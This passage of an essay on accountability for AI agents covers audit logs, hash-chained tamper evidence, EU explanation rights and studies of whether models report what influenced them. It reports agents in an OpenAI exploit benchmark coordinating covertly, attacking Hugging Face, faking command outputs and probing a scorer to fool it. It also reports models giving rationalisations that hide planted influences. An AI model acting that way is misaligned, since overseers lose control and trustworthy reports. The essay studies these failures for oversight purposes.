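| Input | Nine late deliveries, account 4471 | Nine late deliveries, account 4417 |
| Tool and model version | Record-matching tool 2.3, model A (June) | Contract system 5.1, model B (May) |
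| Result | Nine late deliveries reported for account 4417 | Contract with account 4417 cancelled |
| Time | 09:02:39 | 09:10:07 |
| Follows from | Record 30 | Record 31 |

Record 118 looks sensible on its own. The manager wanted fewer late deliveries, this supplier apparently had nine, and the agent had permission to cancel. But the record's last field refers to record 31, where the input listed the late deliveries under account 4471 and the result listed them under 4417. Anyone who compares the two can see the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

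The remaining fields matter in other disputes. If the retailer claimed that the agent had exceeded its instructions, an investigator would check the authority field. An engineer who wants to rerun the task needs the tool and model versions, because the firm may have replaced the model by the time anyone complains.

Suppose the data firm keeps its log private. The retailer's log would contain only the message it received, which reported nine late deliveries for account 4417. The retailer could tell where the figure came from, but not whether the data firm had mixed up two accounts, held bad data or been right. The supplier could still show that the figure was false but could not find out why, and the retailer would struggle to prove a claim against the data firm. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts,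 lists this among the obstacles to human oversight, since the person supervising an agent may see only its final output while another company controls the logs.

The "follows from" field is the hardest to fill in reliably. Software can record everything the model received before it acted, but by action 118 that might include the results of all 117 earlier actions. The agent could name the one it relied on, though a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its action. A better test is to correct the account number at record 31, run the agent again from there and see whether it still cancels the contract. This test needs more than one run because the same model can act differently on the same input.

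### Detecting changes to a log

Once a complaint arrives, a firm has an obvious motive to tidy up its log. Tamper-evident logging lets others detect this. For each record, the software computes a fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i-1))

Here r_i is record number *i* and h_i is its fingerprint. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

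Suppose, for simplicity, that the retailer holds all 140 records and changes the input in record 31 from 4471 to 4417, so that the error disappears. Then h_31 changes, and so does every later fingerprint up to h_140, because the software computed each one from the one before it. Anyone who kept the original h_140 can recompute the chain and see that the final fingerprint no longer matches.

This works only if somebody outside the retailer kept a copy of the fingerprint. Otherwise the retailer could recompute the 110 fingerprints from h_31 onwards in well under a second, and the new chain would be consistent. The retailer therefore has to send fingerprints to someone it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service, before it has a reason to cheat. Sending one as soon as the agent finishes leaves almost no time to alter the log, while sending one every night leaves up to a day.

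A chain also can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. The sub-agent's false result would enter the chain as easily as a correct one, and the fingerprints would still match. A chain can't show that the log is complete, either. The fingerprints stop matching if someone deletes a record later, but they don't reveal an action that the software never logged.

The method could still help with the data firm's private log. The firm could keep the contents private but send the retailer the log's latest fingerprint with each result. If the firm later had to produce the log, the retailer could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten it.

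### The inquiries into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have worked in isolation began exchanging messages, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations then used logs to try to reconstruct what had happened.

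After it was attacked, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could describe the intruder's movements and which credentials it had touched, but at that point it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

The two companies found the connection when they compared their evidence. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate its systems. The next day, according to the report, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. This exchange took place nine days after the agents first broke in.

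Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. While stopping the intrusion, the company had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents were using, and it matched these with its platform's records. Few victims could count on recovering an attacker's logs.

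The most detailed account of the agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers publicly.

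These findings are fairly secure because the investigators could check one set of records against another. The names on the message board were weak evidence of who had written what, since any agent could post under any name and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. But the investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and could trace almost any message to its sender. To test for missing records, they looked for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

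The authority field would have been misleading in this case. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target. But agents used the message board to assign each other work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. A log might therefore contain an instruction for every step of the attack, even though nobody with authority had given any of those instructions.

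Some records were also false. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had deliberately faked by appearing to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious fakes, but acknowledge that subtler ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after it was recorded, but the investigators are clear that agents changed outputs in the transcripts they read. A chain of fingerprints would not have caught this, because the results were already false when the software recorded them.

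OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had sent digital fingerprints of the messages to a separate system as they arrived, the investigators could have checked whether the messages had been changed.

### Motives, and what people knew

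The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI gives a similar account. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the right answer but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it.

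All of this is inference. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most agents apparently had both motives. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and the labels were based largely on the agents' own stated reasoning.

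OpenAI has firmer evidence about the circumstances that prompted the agents' behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that unsolvable tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, whatever each agent was thinking.

Accountability depends more on what people at OpenAI knew than on the agents' goals. Schneier asks why nobody is charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Such a case would probably depend on what staff knew or intended, which even a perfect log of the agents' actions would not establish. Some of the relevant facts are on record, though. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym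 evaluation. The on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected system and made changes, and it restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Nobody independent has tested that claim in public. METR and Redwood had the best access to the records of any outsiders, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions, all about the models and the test they were taking. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had investigated the incident.

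### Finding the error that mattered

Even a complete and truthful log is useful only if someone can find the important record in it. In the supplier's case, there are 140 records to search. Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models could trace a failure to its source in the logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked which agent was responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and only 14.2 per cent for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

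Those figures describe the models of early 2025. Newer ones are far more capable, but Wijk and colleagues, who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading in August 2026, still found it unreliable. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The automated search for faked results missed those faked by the agent that had started the message board.

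The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis agent had perhaps been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them, though they did not notice it doing so.

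They had little alternative. They think careful people with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read so much material in the six days they had. Checking the results by hand was also difficult, because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without pages of context. The supplier's case would be much easier to check. If a model picked out record 31, a person could compare the two account numbers and see in a few seconds whether the model was right.

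A more basic problem with using the decisive error to assign blame is that it is defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the supplier's case, that is the data firm's mix-up at action 31. But the retailer could also have prevented the cancellation at action 118 if its agent had asked the supplier to confirm the late deliveries. The data firm's mistake counts as the decisive error only because it came first. Identifying the earliest mistake is useful to an engineer looking for something to fix, but a court might reasonably care more about the retailer, which decided to let an agent cancel contracts on unchecked data.

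### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee how it runs. Providers, who develop the systems and put them on the market, must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

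None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The duties are also quite general. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended and who checked the result. For other systems it specifies no fields, so a provider need not record which earlier action led to each later one. It also does not require tamper-evident logs. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970,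 was still a draft in 2025.

Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under the firm's control. The retailer would have no duty to keep the data firm's record 31, and the data firm might have none either if its sub-agent did not count as high-risk. Jenkins and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the law, which assigns duties to particular roles, such as provider and deployer, that don't match how an agent's work passes between companies.

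The Act would probably not help the supplier, because cancelling a commercial contract is not among the high-risk uses it lists. It probably would not have covered OpenAI's evaluation either, since it generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Where its logging duties do apply, they require logs to be kept and shown to the authorities on request, but they give an injured person no general right to read them.

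### Who should see the log

There are good reasons not to simply hand logs over. The records that make an agent accountable can also be a form of surveillance, a central difficulty that Jenkins and colleagues call a traceability paradox. For example, a medical agent that could make a fatal mistake needs a detailed log, which will contain many intimate facts about patients. A related trade-off that He and colleagues describe is how often an agent should leave a record that identifies it. If the purchasing agent identifies itself once per session, the retailer's contract system would show that it had connected that morning but might not show which cancellations it made. If it identifies itself with every call, each cancellation is traceable, but any service the agent uses can also link all its calls and learn about its owner's activities.

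Logs can contain dangerous material as well as private information. Hugging Face's records of the attack included real credentials and working attack code. The company first tried to analyse them with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which kept the material under its control.

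Companies also want to protect trade secrets, a reason for withholding material that is harder for outsiders to judge. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the published version and removed other details to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, apart from cases they note in the text. They took no payment, and they praise OpenAI for its openness. They also acknowledge that they made editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Readers can't check their assurance about the removed material, but it is much more credible than the same assurance from OpenAI would be.

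Selective disclosure, which shows a person only the records that bear on their complaint, is a partial answer. The supplier needs records 31 and 118 and perhaps a few between them, but not its competitors' prices or delivery histories. A chain of fingerprints can support this with a small change. The software hashes each record together with a random number and puts the result into the chain in place of the full record. The retailer can then show the supplier record 31 and its random number, the fingerprint h_30, and the hashed versions of records 32 to 140. The supplier can use these to recompute h_140 and confirm that record 31 is genuine without learning what the later records contain. The random numbers prevent the supplier from guessing a competitor's record, hashing the guess and looking for a match.

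The weakness of this arrangement is that the retailer decides which records are relevant. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem when OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much broader set of 1,196, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. Until then, they had mistaken the name of the main coordinating agent for a phase of one of the agents' projects. OpenAI wasn't obliged to provide any of this. The investigators planned to spend two days on its premises but stayed for six, over three visits, because it invited them back.

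Some people want access that doesn't depend on an invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* asked for the kind of access that the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, has to a crash. METR has proposed independent inquiries, which would include tracing misbehaviour back to a model's training. These inquiries would need much deeper access and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, could take weeks or months.

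The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, which the company provided free. The supplier's entire contract may be worth less, so losing it does not justify an investigation on that scale. It would probably be enough for a neutral examiner to open all 140 records, confirm that the retailer had left out nothing relevant, and pass on only those that concerned the supplier. The retailer could agree to this in its contracts. If it refuses, the supplier will need a court that can order disclosure, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows in claims over defective products. The retailer will also need to have kept the log until then. Keeping the log for six months is more than enough if the supplier complains after two days, but people can often bring contract claims years later.

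## Explanations both sides can use, and standards for them

Suppose the supplier sees records 31 and 118 and discovers that the sub-agent confused the supplier's account number with someone else's. This explains how the cancellation happened. The supplier may also want to know why the retailer let software cancel contracts based on a figure nobody had checked, but neither record includes the reason.

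### Causes, reasons and rationalisations

A cause is whatever produced an outcome. For example, the mix-up between accounts 4471 and 4417 is a cause of the cancellation. A reason is a consideration that someone acted on and could try to defend, such as the retailer's judgment that checking every small supplier's record would cost more than an occasional mistake. A rationalisation looks like a reason but had no part in the decision. If the retailer tells the supplier that it wants to buy from fewer firms, but its agent looked only at late deliveries, the retailer is giving a rationalisation, even if the employee who wrote the letter believes it.

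Kropf (2026) uses the example of a nurse who has hurt a patient to separate causes from reasons in *Should Care Robots Answer?* The nurse may not know how the injury happened and still be able to explain what he was trying to do. Kropf holds that the patient's moral judgment of the nurse depends largely on that explanation, which has to be sincere.

The supplier needs to know both the cause, so that it can correct the record, and the reason, so that it can argue that the retailer's policy was careless. A rationalisation can be worse for the supplier than no explanation, because the supplier may respond by cutting its prices for a buyer that never considered them. The retailer also loses if it believes its own rationalisation, because the fault in the account matching remains unfixed.

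### Who owes the explanation

The usual argument for explainable AI is that people who use AI should know what they are doing. A judge who keeps someone in prison longer because software recommends it, without knowing why, is acting partly in ignorance. Coeckelbergh accepts this argument but thinks it leaves out the prisoner. In his view, people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it, and others may do so for those who can't. He considers this at least as important a justification for explanation as the judge's need to understand.

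People must therefore give the explanation, and the software only has to be transparent enough to help them do so. Coeckelbergh points to research showing that people rarely give or expect a complete chain of causes, and instead select what matters to the listener. He sees no reason to ask more of AI's developers and users than of anyone else. But he expects them to be willing and able to work out what affected people want to know, and he suggests asking those people.

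This makes the technical task much easier. The retailer has to establish that the agent would not have cancelled without the false record, and say why it let the agent rely on that record. It doesn't have to explain how billions of numbers inside a model produced the word "cancel". But the retailer also chooses what the explanation includes, so it might describe the data firm's mistake in detail and leave out its own decision not to check the record.

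Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, argues that some machines should answer for themselves. People deal with devices every day but hardly ever with their makers, so sending every question to a human stand-in loses the direct exchange between the one who acted and the one affected. Tigard takes his model of that exchange from the philosopher Michael McKenna, who describes responsibility as a conversation in which someone acts, the affected person objects, and the first person offers an excuse, a justification or an acknowledgement.

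Tigard uses the term "technological answerability" for a machine's capacity to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. An elderly woman might ask her robot assistant why the lights have dimmed and learn that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. A listener might ask a music app why it recommended a song and learn that the record label paid for the recommendation. Neither wants a technical explanation of the model, and Tigard thinks short answers like these would often be enough.

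He limits his claims to devices that people use regularly, leaves accountability and punishment aside, and does not insist that anyone should build such machines. He also takes seriously the worry that devices with ready answers will deceive people, and responds in part that designers can keep a machine's answers recognisably different from a person's. That doesn't seem to be enough, because the listener can know that an app is answering and still never hear about the record label's payment.

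Kropf takes a position between the two, arguing that people can treat care robots as answerable but not accountable, because current robots can meet the sincerity requirement only in a minimal sense. The supplier could benefit from both approaches if the retailer's agent drafted an answer within minutes and a person at the retailer checked, corrected and signed it. The supplier could then hold the retailer to that answer.

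### People invent reasons too

It may seem unfair to complain when a model rationalises its behaviour, because people do so easily too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but when asked about their choice, none of them volunteered that its position had mattered.

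The objection works against anyone who trusts human explanations on the grounds that people can see into their own minds. But accountability depends on that ability less than it appears to. When a retailer says it drops suppliers for lateness, others can ask why it kept some late suppliers. They can also check the stated reason against emails and policies its managers wrote before the complaint, and a court can punish a witness for lying. An agent's stated reason commits nobody until a person adopts it, and another run of the same agent may produce a different reason.

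In one respect, though, a model's reasons are easier to check than a person's. Nobody can repeat a shopper's original choice with the stockings in a different order, but the retailer can rerun its agent with the corrected record. If the agent still cancels the contract, late deliveries don't fully explain its decision, whatever explanation it wrote at the time.

### A long chain of reasonable steps

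In the supplier's case, 87 actions separate the mistake from the cancellation. If someone asks the purchasing agent why it cancelled, it can truthfully answer that the supplier had nine late deliveries on record. The sub-agent can say that it looked up the account and reported what it found. Both answers sound sensible, but neither reveals the mistake.

The retailer also can't give the data firm's reasons. Kropf imagines a patient harmed by the actions of both a nurse and another patient, and thinks it would be odd to ask the nurse to justify what the other patient did. Similarly, the retailer can explain why it trusted the data firm, but only the firm can explain why it matched records as it did. The supplier needs the retailer to ask the firm.

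The history may go back much further. Coeckelbergh mentions the people who provide, collect, sell and analyse data, and software that developers write for one purpose and others use for another. He also warns that the faulty part may not be AI. For example, a broken sensor may have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The supplier's trouble might similarly have started in an ordinary database tool, and then no account of either model's reasoning would reveal it.

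Errors also accumulate when an explanation relies on several stated reasons. If it draws on five steps, and the stated reason for each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

The supplier wants to know why the retailer cancelled the contract when it could have kept it. For that, the supplier needs to know the decisive error and the later points where someone could have caught it, but it doesn't need an explanation of all 140 actions.

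Some chains have no single decisive error. Suppose the retailer drops any supplier that scores below 60. A supplier deserves 70, but three models run by three firms each wrongly take off six points, leaving it with 52. Correcting any one mistake raises the score only to 58, so each firm can truthfully say that its error made no difference. The retailer would have to correct the mistakes in combination to find out what happened, and an honest explanation would have to include all three.

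### Do models report what influenced them?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They can't read those influences directly off the model, so the standard test is to plant one and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice exam questions with and without a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch its answer, they checked whether its reasoning described that influence. DeepSeek-R1, an early model trained to reason at length, described it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for its counterpart without that training. But when the cue was a user asking "Are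 you sure?" after the first answer, every model scored close to zero.

Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and larger models were not clearly better.

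Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was a claim about their own previous answer. The second result is more worrying for long chains, because an agent constantly builds on its earlier conclusions. However, the test used single exam questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The percentages vary considerably with the grading method and between studies. When Young graded the same responses by another method, which accepted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement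 may explain the gap. It is safer to conclude that models differ widely, so a retailer can't assume that its own model is one of the better ones.

A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned them in 93 per cent of its reasoning and never in an answer. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because nobody had asked the models what influenced them. The gap still matters because many commercial developers keep their models' full reasoning private, so a retailer may have only the final answers.

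*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' answers change when a sentence is inserted into their reasoning as if they had written it. The researchers requested lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein, and inserted a sentence telling the model to leave him out. One version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a milder one said that pseudoscientific groups used Einstein's name. Across 50 such requests, the hateful version cut the share of lists with the expected item from over 99 per cent to 26 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8 per cent for two Qwen models.

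When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models disclosed the hateful reason between 1 and 18 per cent of the time. They disclosed the milder one more often, at 14, 35 and 71 per cent. Otherwise they typically gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. These respectable reasons are rationalisations in the strict sense, because the experimenters know what caused the omission. At least one model could evidently still read the inserted sentence, because it acknowledged an irrational instruction in its private reasoning.

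Hao and colleagues say the models concealed the influence, and report that patterns of internal activity associated with deception were strong while the models wrote these explanations. A simpler possibility is that a model asked for a reason produces a plausible one without consulting what it wrote earlier, much as the shoppers did with the stockings, but the supplier would be misled either way. The planted sentences were also bizarre, and a model might report its own reasoning more accurately than it reports a sentence someone else inserted.

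Newer models may not make this easier. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). An investigator can still use a model's stated reasoning to decide where to look, but someone has to test what it suggests before giving it to the supplier as the explanation.

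### How training and prompts change the reasons

The retailer can also influence the reasons its agent gives, perhaps without intending to. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues further trained three fairly small models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, from a dataset that draws on Reddit discussions. They trained a second copy of each model on inverted rules that favoured self-interest. They then posed 100 dilemmas, such as whether an AI administrator should reveal that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism. Each model had to choose an action and justify it, and two researchers sorted samples of the justifications without knowing which version each came from.

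Of the original LLaMA model's sampled justifications, 40 per cent appealed to safety rules and another 40 per cent to moral principles. After training on the inverted rules, 85 per cent appealed to self-interest, often to protect someone's reputation. A system prompt (the standing instruction a deployer writes) that stressed honesty and fairness reversed this, so that every justification from every version of LLaMA appealed to moral principles. With a prompt carrying the opposite message, even the original model's justifications appealed to self-interest 85 per cent of the time.

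These figures come from 20 justifications per condition, so 85 per cent means 17. The effect varied by model. Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons after the inverted training, and Pixtral's answers were often incoherent. The dilemmas all came from two basic scenarios. A single AI model wrote the inverted rules, so its style may explain some of the results. None of the tests involved an agent taking a series of actions.

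The versions trained on inverted rules also tended to state their positions most explicitly and consistently. One recommended announcing that an investigation had found no issues when it had found some, and cited confidentiality and the risk of reputational damage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a muddled excuse at least gives people a reason to distrust it, while a coherent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest. A retailer that chose an agent by how clear and professional its explanations sounded could therefore choose the wrong one.

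They nevertheless want auditors to treat these rationales as testimony, even if they don't match what happened inside the model. They argue that a forum always judges the account an actor offers and never sees the actor's inner processes. But a forum can question human witnesses about inconsistencies and punish them for lying, whereas a few sentences in a prompt that the supplier never sees could change an agent's whole account. The experiment better supports having an auditor compare hundreds of rationales to find out how a firm's training and prompts have affected its agent. For a single complaint, the supplier would want to know at least what the system prompt said.

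### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

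In 2019, Coeckelbergh thought the GDPR gave people a right to information but not to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was actually good.

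When a company assesses someone's credit automatically, its explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice to reach the person's credit profile, but it does not have to disclose its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. If the company believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see (Arthur Cox, 2025).

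Under the judgment, it is also not enough to hand over a complicated formula or describe every step of the process, because most people could not use either. The court suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. By this standard, sending someone all 140 records would not be an explanation, but it might be enough to tell them that the agent would have kept the contract if the record had shown no late deliveries.

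A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA could extend these rights along a chain of firms. As Mondaq summarises it, an automated credit score can count as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. A firm that supplies a decisive score therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying its customer made the decision. However, the data firm in the supplier's case provided a count of late deliveries, not a probability score, so a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning to cover that firm.

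The larger obstacle is that the GDPR protects people, not companies, so two suppliers that lost the same contract through the same error could have different rights. A limited company has no rights under Articles 15 and 22. A sole trader would have a strong claim to an explanation, because her delivery record is probably personal data, the cancellation has a legal effect and nobody at the retailer looked at it.

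Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide these on request, even if a human made the final decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the right.

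The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but the amending law has postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. A right that depends on a system being high-risk will probably have little practical force before then. It's also unclear whether a company can use this right, because the Act doesn't define "affected person". Even if a company can, cancelling an ordinary supply contract is not a listed use. A self-employed courier might be able to use the right, since the list includes systems that decide whether to end work-related contracts.

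Lawmakers chose to leave this gap for businesses, but they have chosen differently elsewhere. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces to give business sellers a statement of reasons when suspending or removing them. That requirement doesn't depend on the seller being a natural person.

### Technical standards

Engineering standards describe in more detail what an explanation could contain, but they give the supplier no right to one. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets separate levels of transparency in autonomous systems for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, because each group needs different information. At one of the user levels, a user can ask the system what it has just done and why, and get a brief answer immediately. This is close to Tigard's proposal, but the supplier doesn't use the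 retailer's agent, so it would count as a member of the public.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes methods for making AI systems explainable and what different groups may want from them. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the information an organisation might disclose about a system. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages AI. Its suggested controls include a way for outsiders to report harm, which would at least give the supplier somewhere to complain if a retailer adopted it.

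All of these are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Following them also wouldn't guarantee a true explanation, because a system can offer a "Why?" button that produces a rationalisation. A supplier with enough bargaining power, which most small suppliers lack, could ask for a contract term that requires the retailer to explain any cancellation and test the explanation by rerunning the agent.

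### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Experiments show that explanations can affect how fair a decision seems. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge automated loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Some participants' comments suggested that too much information could hinder understanding.

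The style of an explanation may matter less than designers hope. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with different scenarios and explanation styles. Style mainly affected people's sense of justice when they could compare several styles, but the supplier will probably see only one.

Both studies measured people's opinions about fairness, not whether they could find and correct a mistake. The two may conflict, because someone who thinks a wrong decision is fair has less reason to challenge it. An experiment more useful to the supplier would give people decisions with known errors, vary the explanations between groups, and count how many errors each group overturned.

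Even without such a count, there is good reason to think some explanations are easier to contest than others. If the retailer cites a high "supplier risk rating", the supplier has nothing to compare it with, just as Houston's teachers had no way to check their scores. But if the retailer cites nine late deliveries, the supplier can look at its own delivery notes and see that there were none.

### A sample account

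The example letter below assumes that the retailer has obtained record 31 from the data firm, and that a manager with the power to reinstate contracts has checked the facts and signed the letter.

> On 3 March we cancelled your contract, account 4417. Our purchasing agent, which is an AI system, made the decision. Nobody here reviewed it before it took effect.
>
> The agent acted on a report that you had made nine late deliveries. The report was wrong. Another supplier with a similar account number made those deliveries, and software at the firm that provides our delivery histories confused the two accounts. We have corrected the record and run the agent again 20 times, and it kept your contract every time. Your delivery notes should agree with the corrected record, a copy of which I enclose. Please tell me if they do not.
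>
> The data firm could have prevented this by matching names as well as account numbers. We could have prevented it by asking you about the late deliveries before we acted. We did not require that check for small contracts because we wanted to save time. I approved that policy, and it was a mistake.
>
> Your contract is in force again from today. The agent can no longer cancel any contract until the supplier has had five working days to reply. We are also reviewing every cancellation this year that relied on the same data. Please send me details of any orders you lost, so that we can discuss compensation. If you think I have left something out, call me on the number below and I will look into it myself.
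>
> Head of Purchasing

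## Time to object, and points where an agent must stop

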